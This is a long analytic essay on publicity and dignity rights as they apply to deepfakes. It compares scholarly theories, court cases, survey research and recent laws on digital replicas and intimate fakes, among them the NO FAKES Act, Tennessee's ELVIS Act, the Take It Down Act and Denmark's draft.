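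None of this helps the colleague much, because in most of these states the user's purpose defeats her claim. He made the video out of spite, not for advertising or trade. Her best chance is California's common law, which does not require the user's advantage to be commercial.

### Four interests under one name

Post and Rothman blame the confusion on how the law defines the wrong. Defamation law is about injury to reputation, and its requirements follow from that. The right of publicity forbids the unauthorised use of an identity, but does not specify the harm that makes this use wrong. They identify four interests that people sue to protect under this right, and propose treating each as if it were a separate tort.

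| Interest | What the claimant would have to show | What she would not have to show |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | She deliberately created a performance, and someone used it without her consent | Fame, market value or a commercial use |
| **Commercial value** | The use misled people about her endorsement, reduced the established value of her identity, or saved an advertiser the fee for it | Humiliation |
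| **Control** | Someone used her identity without her consent | Any loss or offence |
| **Dignity** | The use would be "highly offensive" to a reasonable person | Market value or financial loss |

Zacchini's claim concerned a performance. A hairdresser whose online tutorial someone copied would have the same kind of claim, even if she had never earned anything from it. The interest also covers new performances made from recordings of old ones. A studio that digitally reworked Tom Cruise's footage from *Top Gun* into a sequel could violate his right of performance, but hiring an actor to imitate him would not. A clone of the singer's voice is harder to classify, because it derives from her recordings but need not contain any part of them. Counting it as a use of her performances would extend Post and Rothman's argument to a technology they did not discuss.

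The interest in commercial value covers the *Fraley* users and the talk-show host Johnny Carson, who sued a company that sold "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. Nobody was likely to think Carson had endorsed the toilets, but the judges worried that the association would make his name less valuable. An unknown person has no established value to lose in that way, though she can complain about a false endorsement or an advertiser who used her face without paying.

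The dignity-based conception combines control and dignity, which Post and Rothman usefully separate. Control protects a person's independence, so that nobody else decides what she appears to stand for. Dignity, in their sense, protects the respect that people depend on from one another to keep a stable sense of who they are. Suppose the user had made a cheerful birthday video in which the colleague dances well. A right of control would forbid the video unless she had agreed to it, but a right of dignity would allow it because no reasonable person would find it highly offensive.

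Post and Rothman are wary of a general right of control. Lawyers have sued over unwanted listings in online directories, and a veto over every use of one's name would take much ordinary information out of circulation. The "highly offensive" test avoids this problem but makes the right depend on custom. In 1902 many people thought it an outrage to print a young woman's photograph without permission, and far fewer would say so today. The test may also not protect someone whose objection is sincere but unusual, such as a person whose religion forbids images of the living. The colleague could satisfy either standard if a court would recognise these interests without a commercial use.

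### Dignity with a property label

Goodyear wants courts to do that, and describes the injury in more detail as a loss of control, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people to actors managing the impression they make on an audience. A photograph of a real drunken evening takes away some of that control, but the person in it did what it shows. In a fake, somebody else decides what she appears to do. Her reputation can suffer even if nobody believes the video, because viewers may still associate her with what they saw. Shame can also lead her to give up work, as it did for one woman who stopped writing after someone made sexual deepfakes of her.

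The three harms don't always occur together. The video can damage the victim's reputation only if other people see it, and she can feel shame only if she finds out about it. But Goodyear accepts that the victim loses some control as soon as the video exists.

Goodyear's remedy draws on both conceptions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The colleague might be able to sue the user for defamation, but she could not use that claim to make a platform remove the video. However, Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". If the right of publicity falls within that exception, a platform that ignored her complaint could be liable. That risk would push platforms to adopt the takedowns Goodyear proposes, which eBay already uses against counterfeit jewellery.

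Courts disagree about whether the exception covers publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, limits it to federal intellectual property, which leaves out publicity rights because they come from state law. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that a state publicity right can qualify. In 2023 a federal court in New York held that New York's right does not qualify, because it concerns "injury to the person not to the property".

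The New York decision points to a weakness in Goodyear's plan. Goodyear wants judges to classify the right as intellectual property, so that it applies to platforms, but to interpret it as a protection for dignity. A judge persuaded that the right protects dignity has a reason to conclude that it is not intellectual property. Goodyear replies that intellectual property can also protect dignity. American copyright law gives this reply some support, because it lets some artists object to the distortion of their work even after they have sold it. Calling the right property could also strengthen the record company's claim to the singer's voice. Congress avoided the question for intimate images with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which imposes a removal duty directly on platforms.

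Goodyear would also drop the requirement of a commercial purpose and ask only whether the user gained some advantage, as California's common law does. A law that requires a commercial purpose mostly protects people whose faces are worth money, but the victims of deepfakes include middle-school pupils and their teachers. People who make fakes choose their victims for a reason, which may be lust, revenge or money.

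Counting satisfied spite as an advantage would give the colleague a claim, but almost everyone would then meet the requirement. Satisfying one's curiosity would count too, so a biographer would also gain an advantage. Some other part of the law would have to distinguish the humiliating video from the biography. Post and Rothman's "highly offensive" test could do that, and it has the merit of depending on how the fake treats the victim rather than on what its maker gained.

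### Wrongs that do no damage

A defender of the property-based conception might answer that the colleague has hurt feelings but has lost nothing that the law should restore. Property law gives this answer little support, because a harmless trespass is still a wrong and can cost the trespasser a large sum. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company dragged a mobile home across an elderly Wisconsin couple's snow-covered field after they had refused permission. The jury awarded $1 for the trespass and $100,000 to punish the company, and the state's Supreme Court upheld both. The property-based conception of identity measures the wrong by lost value, so it is narrower than ordinary ownership.

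The philosopher Arthur Ripstein made a similar point in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) by imagining that he lets himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off, and you may never know.

Ripstein argues against Mill's principle that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. He says the nap wrongs you even though it harms nobody, because you are the one entitled to decide who uses your bed and for what. Like Kant, he thinks that people are free when nobody else gets to decide what purposes their bodies and belongings will serve. One could object that the nap does cause harm, since everyone's home would be less secure if strangers could come in. That would explain why a society wants a rule against such naps, but not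 why you in particular have a complaint about this one.

The argument works less well for faces than for beds. People can easily stay out of each other's houses, but they cannot talk, remember or draw without using other people's names and faces. If every unapproved use were a trespass, people would have the unlimited right of control that worries Post and Rothman.

Suppose the user makes the video of the colleague, watches it once alone and deletes it. Ripstein's reasoning suggests that he has wronged her by using her likeness for his own purposes. But making the video is also close to imagining her drunk, which she has no right to forbid. The main difference is that other people could have seen the video if he had kept it, which is a risk of harm. So Ripstein gives good reason to think that a wrong does not require a loss, but leaves open how far a person's authority over her likeness extends.

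Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that we need a separate right to privacy. In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), she argues that anyone who violates a person's privacy also violates another of that person's rights, such as a right over their property or body. In one of her examples, a man keeps a pornographic picture in a wall safe, and someone looks at it through the wall with a special X-ray device. Thomson says the onlooker does wrong because the man owns the picture, and an owner may stop others from looking at what he owns. If she is right, we can explain each case by the ordinary right involved, without appealing to dignity.

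The video of the colleague is hard to explain this way. The user may own the photograph he uploaded, and he has not touched her, followed her or listened in on her. If he passes the video off as real, he may have violated her right not to be defamed. If he labels it as a fake, the defamation explanation becomes much weaker, and Thomson's method works only if people have a right over their own likeness, which is what is in question.

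T. M. Scanlon replied to Thomson in the same year. He agreed that privacy involves many different rights but thought they rest on a common interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. In his view, ownership helps mark the boundaries but isn't the reason for having them. This seems the better approach for likenesses, because it lets us ask directly what interest the colleague has in not appearing in the video. Goodyear's three harms are a reasonable start.

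### Money for an affront

A court that accepts that there can be a wrong without a loss still has to decide what to award. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with this in 1958 in the *Herrenreiter* ("gentleman rider") case. The maker of a tonic with a reputation for increasing sexual potency had advertised it with a picture of a man on a show-jumping horse, without his consent. The rider was a part-owner of a brewery who competed as an amateur. A lower court awarded him 10,000 marks as the fee he could have charged.

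The Federal Court of Justice let the rider keep the 10,000 marks but rejected the reason for the award. He would not have advertised the tonic at any price, and awarding him a fee would imply that he would have accepted the humiliation for money. The court instead compensated him for the non-financial injury, which was a bold step because the German civil code allowed such compensation only where a statute provided for it. The judges relied on the constitution's protection of dignity and on an analogy with false imprisonment, for which the code did allow it. Like the Georgia judges in *Pavesich*, they thought using a man's face against his will took away a kind of freedom.

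German courts soon limited these awards to serious violations, and the Federal Court of Justice later changed its position on fees. In a 2006 case about a politician's picture in a car-hire advertisement, it held that the usual fee can be due even if the person would have refused to appear. The fee then measures what the advertiser saved, and the humiliation is a separate matter. This improves on both earlier positions, because a company should not pay less for using the face of someone who would have refused.

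China removed its commercial requirement by legislation. Its General Principles of Civil Law of 1986 prohibited using a citizen's portrait without consent "for profit". The Civil Code that replaced them in 2021 has no such condition. Unless the law provides otherwise, nobody may make, use or publish a person's likeness without consent, and the code specifically mentions forging a likeness with information technology. On this wording, the colleague would have a claim as soon as the user made the video, but the code allows compensation for her distress only if it is serious.

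Money may do little to remedy the injury. Kwall (2009) argues in *A Perspective on Human Dignity, the First Amendment and the Right of Publicity* that the injury is greatest when someone uses a person in an objectionable setting, and that neither damages nor an injunction can then undo it. This applies to celebrities as well as everyone else.

### The actor and the clerk

The two ways of measuring the wrong can give very different amounts, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose someone makes the same short fake video of two people, in which each appears as a drunk customer abusing a waiter. One is an actor who charges $200,000 to appear in an advertisement. The other is a clerk in a council office, and an advertiser could hire an equally unknown person for $200. A court values the humiliation at $20,000 for each of them. Suppose there is also a flattering fake of each of them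 driving a new car. The court values that affront at $1,000, since the only complaint is that nobody asked them.

| | Actor | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| **Drunken video, by lost licence fee** | $200,000 | $200 |
| **Drunken video, by dignitary injury** | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Car video, by lost licence fee** | $200,000 | $200 |
| **Car video, by dignitary injury** | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The licence fee depends only on who is in the video, not on what it shows. That is reasonable for the car video, at least if a dealer uses it in an advertisement, because the actor has then lost a sale. But for the drunken video, it implies that the clerk is wronged a thousandth as much as the actor.

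The actor would charge more to appear as an abusive drunk than as a happy driver, so the fee does reflect the content. But the extra charge would be for the indignity, so the fee would become a better measure only by including indignity, the consideration it was supposed to replace.

The actor and the clerk also may not suffer equally. Millions of people may see the actor's video, but he has a publicist, and many viewers will suspect it is fake. The clerk's video may reach only forty people, but she has to work with them. A court could reasonably award either of them more, depending on facts about their lives rather than their fees.

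Adding the two measures together doesn't help much either. For the drunken video, the actor's total would be $220,000 and the clerk's $20,200, so his case would still look about eleven times as serious as hers, only because his fee is higher. California's statute would also treat her oddly. Under it, she could claim at least $750 if a business used her face in an advertisement, nearly four times what it would have cost to hire her, but nothing if someone made the drunken video purely to humiliate her.

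### What the public objects to

Post and Rothman's "highly offensive" test depends on shared norms, so it matters what people find offensive. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults about videos that show a person doing something they never did. They compared pornographic fakes with other kinds, and fakes labelled as fictional with unlabelled ones. If a fake were wrong only because it deceives people, labelling it as fictional should remove most of the wrong.

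Respondents considered pornographic fakes extremely harmful, and most wanted criminal penalties for the people who made them. Labeling the videos as fake did not make them seem less wrong. In a follow-up study, respondents judged creating and spreading a pornographic fake to be as harmful as spreading a real intimate video without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. These results are difficult to explain by deception or lost fees, but they fit the dignity-based conception well.

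The results for other fakes fit it less well. Respondents thought a non-pornographic fake was substantially less wrong if it carried a label, or if it did not show something inherently defamatory, such as illegal drug use. For these videos, people seem to object mainly to the risk that viewers will believe something bad and untrue about the person. That objection is closer to defamation law than to a general right over one's likeness, and Kugler and Pace conclude that American law can probably reach non-pornographic fakes only through defamation. The results also suggest that many people would think the colleague's video much less serious if the user had clearly labeled it as fake.

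Goodyear notes that respondents also judged fakes of friends and private individuals to be worse than fakes of celebrities. Ranking the fakes by lost licence fees would give the opposite order.

Two later surveys focus on sexual fakes. In *Violation of my body*, Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States how they would feel about fakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed the creation of fakes, especially sexual ones, and opposed sharing them even more, though some thought it more acceptable to seek them out. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, though very few of those victims can have had faces that advertisers would pay to use.

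Surveys like these measure what people believe is wrong, and people can be mistaken. Their answers about imaginary videos may also differ from their reactions to real ones. Still, the difference between sexual and other fakes matters for how a model might handle a request, although none of these researchers studied that decision. A user who wants a sexual fake of a colleague cannot make it acceptable by promising to label it. A label would help more with the drunken video, but only while it stays attached, and Goodyear points out that users can easily remove a watermark before sharing a fake.

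## How do new laws on digital replicas combine the two conceptions?

*Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) cites a count of 122 new American laws on deepfakes between January 2023 and May 2025. Many such laws govern digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made images, voices or performances of an identifiable person. The most closely watched proposal, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, would create a national right over digital replicas. Tennessee and New York already have state versions. Congress and the European Union have acted against sexual fakes, and Denmark has proposed to protect everyone's face and voice.

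| Measure | Status | Can the holder sell the right? | Must the victim have lost money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NO FAKES Act** | Bill before the Senate | Not during life; licences of up to ten years | No, there is a minimum award of $5,000 |
| **Tennessee's ELVIS Act** | In force since July 2024 | Yes | No |
| **New York's law on dead performers** | Amended December 2025 | Yes, the heirs can | No, but the dead person must have performed for a living |
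| **Take It Down Act** | Law since May 2025 | There is no right to sell | No |
| **Denmark's proposal** | Draft of July 2025 | The draft works through consent to uses | No |
| **EU ban on systems for intimate fakes** | Agreed May 2026 | There is no right to sell | No |

None of these measures requires the victim to prove a financial loss, so on that point legislators have sided with the dignity-based conception. They disagree about whether the right can be sold, and the NO FAKES Act has different rules on this for the living and the dead.

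### A property right that nobody can sell

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. The bill calls this "a property right" but makes it "not assignable during the life of the individual". In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee extended this ban to forced transfers, such as those in bankruptcy or by court order. Under that wording, the Goldman family could not have taken over O.J. Simpson's right to authorise digital replicas of himself. State law would still govern mugs printed with an old photograph of him, because the photograph is not a newly created replica.

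The property label has a practical use. The bill classifies itself as intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, so platforms could not use Section 230 immunity against claims under it. Goodyear had hoped courts would treat state publicity rights the same way.

A living person could license the right, even exclusively, for up to ten years at a time. An adult would have to sign the licence personally, and it would have to include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A minor's licence would need a court's approval, could last five years at most and would end when the minor turned eighteen. Brooke Shields had no such safeguards when her mother consented to the photographs of her, though the bill would not have covered real photographs.

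Ten years is much longer than the one to three years Rothman suggested in 2012. A singer who granted a label an exclusive licence at nineteen might be unable to release her own voice clone until she was twenty-nine. After that, the label could keep selling songs it had already made with the clone, on the terms of the old licence, but it would need new permission to make more.

The bill also exempts licences under a collective bargaining agreement from all its limits on licences, provided the agreement deals with digital replicas. As worded, the exemption covers the limits for children, so a union agreement could in principle replace both the judge's approval and the expiry at eighteen. A good union might negotiate better terms than the bill's, but the bill doesn't require it to.

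The bill would give less help to singers who have already signed contracts. Where a licence or contract covers the conduct, the bill imposes liability only if the parties signed it after the bill became law. If the singer's assignment from ten years ago is broad enough to cover a clone, she could not use the new right against her label. She would have to rely on state law and argue about what the old wording meant.

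The restrictions on sale would mostly end when a person dies. Heirs would inherit the right and could sell it or license it for longer than ten years. The right would last ten years after death for everyone, including people who never used their identity commercially. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to seventy years after the death, if they showed authorised public use in the last two years of each period.

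Both women's heirs would get the same initial term of ten years, but renewal favours the singer's heirs because her voice still earns money. The committee made renewal very easy for performers' heirs by counting a recording or film on sale as public use. The singer's heirs could keep renewing as long as somebody sold her old albums. The colleague from the humiliating video left no albums, so her family would probably lose the right when the initial term ended.

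### What the clerk and the colleague could claim

An individual who publicly posts an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 for each work. A company that is not an online platform would owe at least $25,000. Victims with larger actual damages could claim those instead, together with the profits from the use. The court could add punitive damages for malice. A victim who wins would also recover her lawyers' fees, which may matter more than the minimum award to someone deciding whether to sue.

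These rules would bring the awards in the invented example of the actor and the clerk much closer together. If an individual posted the drunken video of each of them, and a court counted only the lost licence fee as actual damages, the actor would get $200,000 and the clerk, whose fee is $200, would get $5,000. His award would be forty times hers, although his fee is a thousand times hers.

The gap would shrink further if humiliation also counted as actual damages, a term the bill does not define. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court read the same words in the federal Privacy Act as covering only financial harm, though partly because the defendant was the government. Congress could avoid the argument by stating that actual damages include distress.

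The colleague would have a claim if the user posted the video of her publicly. She would not need to show that he wanted to make money or that the video was highly offensive, and he could not defend himself by labelling it as a fake. The cheerful video of her dancing on her birthday would also break the rule, unless an exception applied. Of Post and Rothman's four interests, the bill protects control, and it limits that control through exceptions for uses such as news, biography and satire.

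But the bill covers only replicas that someone makes available to the public. The user could make the video and watch it alone without liability, and a court would have to decide whether a staff group chat counts as the public. The company whose AI system made the video would usually not be liable either. The bill targets products designed mainly to copy specific people without permission, and it shields the makers of other tools from liability for replicas that users publish. So the law would largely not govern whether a general-purpose model makes the video or declines.

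A platform would become liable only after it received a notice or deliberately avoided one. It would then have to take the video down, and sites built around users' uploads would also have to remove exact copies. The colleague could get a subpoena to identify an anonymous uploader. These provisions would help her more than a right she could sell would.

One clause brings commercial value back in. If a replica resembles a real person purely by coincidence, that person has no claim if she is unknown to the public or her likeness has no commercial value. This is reasonable up to a point, since any invented face will resemble somebody. But the bill already requires most defendants to know that they are using an unauthorised replica, so an innocent maker would rarely owe anything before a complaint. The clause matters more afterwards, when a film star could insist on removal but an unknown clerk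 could not.

### Tennessee and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act) gives ordinary people similar protection but lets them sell their rights. It replaced the state's old publicity statute in 2024, largely because of concern about voice clones. The act prohibits people from making someone's voice or likeness publicly available when they know the use is unauthorised, even if it isn't commercial. It also covers software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person. Yet it classifies the rights over a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness as "freely assignable" property.

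In Tennessee, a person's identity is like land in that it can be sold and is protected against misuse even when the misuse does no harm. The colleague would have a strong claim under this law if the user published the video, but the singer would lose to her label if she had validly assigned her rights to it.

The NO FAKES Act would override some state laws on replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, but it would preserve state claims that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore survive, according to a law firm's summary of the bill (Donaldson, 2026). If a singer signed a contract after the federal law took effect, her label would probably need a federal licence as well as a Tennessee assignment, because she would still hold a separate federal right that she could not assign.

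New York's recent change concerns only the dead. In 2020 the state created a right against digital replicas of dead performers, meaning people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. Originally, the right covered only uses likely to deceive the public, and a film studio could avoid liability by stating conspicuously in the credits that nobody had authorised the replica. In December 2025 the legislature removed the deception requirement, so a disclaimer no longer prevents liability.

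The old rule mainly protected audiences. A dead actor's family could object to a convincing forgery but not to a performance that everyone knew was artificial. Under the new rule, the family or a company that has bought the rights can refuse either one. That fits the idea that a person may be wronged even when nobody is fooled, but the benefit now goes to whoever holds the right, who may never have met the actor. New York's dignity-based rule also covers only people who earned money by performing, so a dead clerk gets no comparable protection.

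On the same day, New York's governor signed a different law requiring advertisers to disclose when they use a "synthetic performer". Requiring disclosure protects audiences directly, which is easier than protecting them through a right that an actor's heirs can sell. The federal bill might also create a dispute about New York's amended rule on replicas, because the claim existed on 2 January 2025 but its wider scope did not.

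### Intimate images

Sexual fakes have led to laws that do not create property rights. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. For a fake of an adult, the publisher must have intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* described the Act's other main element, a process for making social media companies take such images down. Platforms must do so within 48 hours of a valid request.

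This law gives the victim no right that she could sell to an employer or a studio. If she agrees to the making of an image, that does not count as agreeing to its publication, which is as narrow a reading of consent as the one in *Pavesich*. She cannot sue under the Act and has to rely on prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, to enforce it. Rothman points out that a federal judge in Texas has suggested that Section 230 may still protect platforms from liability, which would considerably weaken their duty to remove images.

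The EU ban applies at an earlier stage, to the systems that make the images. In January 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children. That May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including general-purpose systems whose makers have not taken reasonable precautions. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

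This rule is much stronger than the NO FAKES Act's rule for general-purpose tools, but it covers a narrower subject. Neither the EU ban nor the Take It Down Act would help the colleague if a fake video showed her drunk but fully dressed. Kugler and Pace found that the public makes a similar distinction between sexual and other fakes.

### Faces in copyright law

Denmark's draft would cover the drunken video. It would forbid publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent, and the protection would last until fifty years after the person's death. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt. The government put the rule in the Copyright Act, so many newspapers reported that Danes would own the copyright in their own faces.

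That description is misleading because copyright protects works that people create, and people don't create their own faces. The Danish rule would be in the same statute as copyright, but it would apply even to people who had never made or sold anything. Haemmerli's objection to treating identity as a manufactured object therefore has less force here than one might expect from the statute's name.

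Copyright itself can take control away from the person depicted. Rothman discussed this problem in a 2025 lecture, *Copyrighting People*, and again in *Reframing Deepfakes*. A person cannot be copyrighted, but a recording of her can, and a studio or label often owns that copyright. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the singer Debra Laws sued after a new song used one of her recordings without her permission. The Ninth Circuit held that federal copyright law allowed the copyright owner to license the recording and displaced her state-law claim.

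It is still unclear whether a digital replica can itself be copyrighted. If it can, a company that built a replica of a singer with permission might later claim the right to use it in new works. The singer, who agreed to one replica, might then lose control of later ones.

Since copyright law displaces state claims more readily than federal ones, the NO FAKES Act could give performers a stronger position than Laws had. But it would not have helped Laws herself, because the bill's definition of a digital replica excludes sampling and remixing done with the copyright owner's permission. The label could still put a few seconds of her old recording into somebody else's song, but it would need her permission to make her voice sing new words.

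### Permission that the person never really gave

Rothman sorts deepfakes of people into four kinds by whether the person depicted authorised them and whether they deceive the public. An unauthorised deepfake imitates someone who never agreed to it, as the 2023 song "Heart on My Sleeve" did with Drake and The Weeknd. An authorised one has the person's real agreement, as when Eminem danced with a younger digital version of himself in a music video. A fictional deepfake, such as the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, depicts nobody who exists.

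The remaining kind, which Rothman calls "deceptively-authorized", has legal permission but not the knowing approval of the person depicted. She may have signed a broad contract years earlier, or somebody else may own her rights. The label's clone of the singer's voice is a clear example. The label could truthfully tell listeners that it had authorisation, and they would naturally assume that she had agreed.

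Rothman's example is a lawsuit by two voice actors against Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech software. According to the actors, Lovo paid them for recordings, told them these were for "research purposes only", and then offered its customers clones of their voices. In 2025 a federal court in New York allowed their claims under the state's privacy statute to proceed. The actors could sue because Lovo had exceeded the permission they gave it. A broader contract might have made the same clones lawful, even though the actors would have known no more about them.

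Rothman argues that laws allowing this kind of authorisation can make the problem worse, because they give companies a legitimate market in replicas that the people depicted never approved. This argument is convincing against the ELVIS Act, because the Act lets a label buy a singer's voice outright, and the label's permission is then enough, whatever the singer thinks of the result.

Rothman's criticism is less convincing against the present NO FAKES Act. She was criticising the 2025 version, which let an "authorized representative" sign for the person, so an agent could have approved replicas without consulting the person being replicated. The committee's 2026 amendment requires a living adult's own signature, so an agent could no longer approve replicas alone. But Rothman also asked whether a phrase like "in audio-visual works" would count as a reasonably specific description of the intended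 uses. If it does, the singer could sign the licence herself and still not know what her clone would sing.

A stricter rule would require the singer's approval for each song or advertisement. This would burden a film studio that needs to alter hundreds of shots, but the studio could ask for approval of a whole role and its script. A label that wants to release ten new songs in her voice could play them to her first.

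Rothman also objects that the bill does little about replicas that deceive the public with the person's full approval. If the singer agrees to the clone and the label sells the results as her own new performances, her listeners have a complaint even though she does not. Rothman is right about the bill, which mentions false impressions only in its exception for documentaries and biographies. But this is a weaker reason to oppose it, since a right that belongs to the singer is a poor way to protect her audience from something she has agreed to. A disclosure rule like New York's for advertisements would protect listeners better.

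### The case for licensing

Supporters of the NO FAKES Act include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), Universal and Warner Music, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026). Performers' unions and record companies reply to critics of licensing that performers need a right they can license, because licences give performers income and make their consent enforceable. Mitch Glazier of the RIAA said the bill provides "important protections" while "reducing litigation".

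Performers can already earn some income from digital replicas. YouTube obtained permission from nine singers, including John Legend and Sia, to let users generate songs in their voices, and the reading app Speechify offers a clone of Snoop Dogg's voice. Some performers want replicas for their own use. The singer FKA twigs told a Senate subcommittee in 2024 that she had developed a digital version of herself to speak to fans and journalists in other languages, and asked the senators to protect her from replicas she had not approved.

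The argument about enforcement is also fairly strong, because a record company can pay people to search the internet for clones of a singer's voice, which a working singer cannot do regularly herself. The bill would let a company with an exclusive recording contract sue over unauthorised replicas of its artist, even though the company could not own her right. This helps when a stranger makes the clone but not when the label does, and in that case the union and the record companies have different interests.

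SAG-AFTRA shares part of Rothman's concern. She notes that the union worries about studios using copyright and old employment contracts to justify new replicas. Its 2023 contract with the film studios required consent and a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, a phrase that now appears in the Senate bill. But unions can also weaken individual consent. A 2024 California law on digital replica contracts lets a union agree to terms for its members, and Rothman objects that the union does not have to consult the individual performer.

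These arguments all support licences without requiring outright sale. The record companies back a bill that would never let them own a living singer's replica right, which suggests that they can do business without owning it. The *Haelan* judges may have been right that advertisers pay more for exclusivity, but an exclusive licence for a few years provides that. With shorter licences and more specific consent, the industry would mainly lose the ability to use a performer in ways she would refuse if asked.

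### The bill's progress

The 2026 bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Its sponsors introduced it on 20 May, and the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. On 30 September its lead Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block.

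Ted Cruz of Texas blocked the bill, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported. Cruz had voted for it in committee and was the lead sponsor of the Take It Down Act. He objected that the bill might apply to satire and to the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, but offered to keep working on the text with Blackburn. If the House and Senate do not both pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

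## When may a person be depicted or discussed against their wishes?

Ted Cruz's worry about satire applies to the dignity-based conception as a whole. If using a person's identity can wrong them without costing them money, a senator can object to a cartoon, a film star to a biography and a company director to a newspaper investigation. The same difficulty arises when a woman asks an AI system for advice about a bullying manager, because she has to describe him and he would probably rather she didn't. A rule against offending anyone's dignity could give all these people a veto over what others say about them, and people with a lot to hide would have the strongest reason to use it.

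American courts handle such conflicts under the First Amendment's free speech protections. The amendment restrains governments, so a private developer could lawfully build a model that refuses to write any satire. The courts' reasoning therefore applies to models only by analogy, but it is useful because judges have spent more than a century deciding which objections from unwilling subjects should succeed.

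### Matching the interest to the kind of speech

Decisions by American state courts are hard to reconcile. In 2003 Missouri's Supreme Court ruled against a comic-book author who had named a character Tony Twistelli after the hockey player Tony Twist. It asked whether the author was mainly exploiting the commercial value of Twist's name. In the same year California's Supreme Court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into the "Autumn brothers", after asking whether the comic had transformed them into something new.

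Post and Rothman think no single test can work, because the right of publicity protects such different interests. They want courts to identify the interest at stake (performance, commercial value, control or dignity) and then the kind of speech the claim would restrict (public discourse, commercial speech or commodities). Public discourse is the speech through which people form public opinion. It includes books, films, news, art, comedy and social media posts, however trivial, and it gets the strongest protection because in a democracy the public decides what is worth discussing. Commercial speech, mainly advertising for ordinary goods and services, gets much less. Commodities are objects such as mugs and pencil erasers that carry somebody's face.

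A claim about a performance can succeed even against a news broadcast. Hugo Zacchini's did because the station had shown his whole act. Post and Rothman would limit claims for a celebrity's reduced market value, or for an unpaid fee, to commercial settings such as advertising. A bad review or a tabloid exposé can make an actor lose work, but they think it obvious that the right of publicity should not cover either.

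A general right to control how one is depicted or discussed is least suited to public discourse. Post and Rothman fear, for example, that Europe's "right to be forgotten" could remove large amounts of public information from internet searches. Such a right does little damage in advertising, because a company that can't use one person's face can hire someone else.

Goods that carry a person's likeness are the hardest cases to judge. California's Supreme Court held that an artist's realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, which he also sold on T-shirts, violated the dead comedians' rights. A federal appeals court later protected a print of Tiger Woods winning the Masters golf tournament, although the artist had drawn Woods just as realistically.

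### What is left of dignity in public discourse

Dignity claims by public figures have mostly failed. *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement, labeled a parody in small print, in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress, but in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the magazine. It reasoned that jurors asked to punish "outrageous" speech would punish opinions they disliked. A public figure would have to show a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

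In 2001, the actor Dustin Hoffman lost a case that looks like an early deepfake dispute. A magazine had digitally put his head, from a still of the film *Tootsie*, on another body for an article about women's fashion. Lemley notes that the Ninth Circuit required Hoffman to prove that the magazine meant readers to believe they were seeing his own body, and overturned the judgment he had won.

Post and Rothman point to a small class of speech about "matters of purely private concern", which can lose its usual protection even when it appears in a newspaper or online. This class matters mainly for dignity claims. Courts in Illinois, Vermont and Wisconsin have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, and the public rarely needs to see the victim's body to form an opinion.

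The colleague in the humiliating video has a much stronger legal position than Falwell had. She is a private person, so she would not normally have to prove actual malice in a defamation case, and whether she drinks is of no concern to anyone outside her office. But if the user labelled the video as a fake, she would have to rely on the argument about private concern, and it is unclear how far courts would extend that argument to fakes that don't show nudity.

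### Lemley's doubts about a return to privacy

Rothman's 2018 book *The Right of Publicity* argues that the right grew too large once lawyers treated it as intellectual property, and that returning it to its roots in privacy would help contain it. In his review of the book, Lemley agrees with her about most cases and accepts that a personal right would be harder to sell, but he doubts that it would interfere less with speech.

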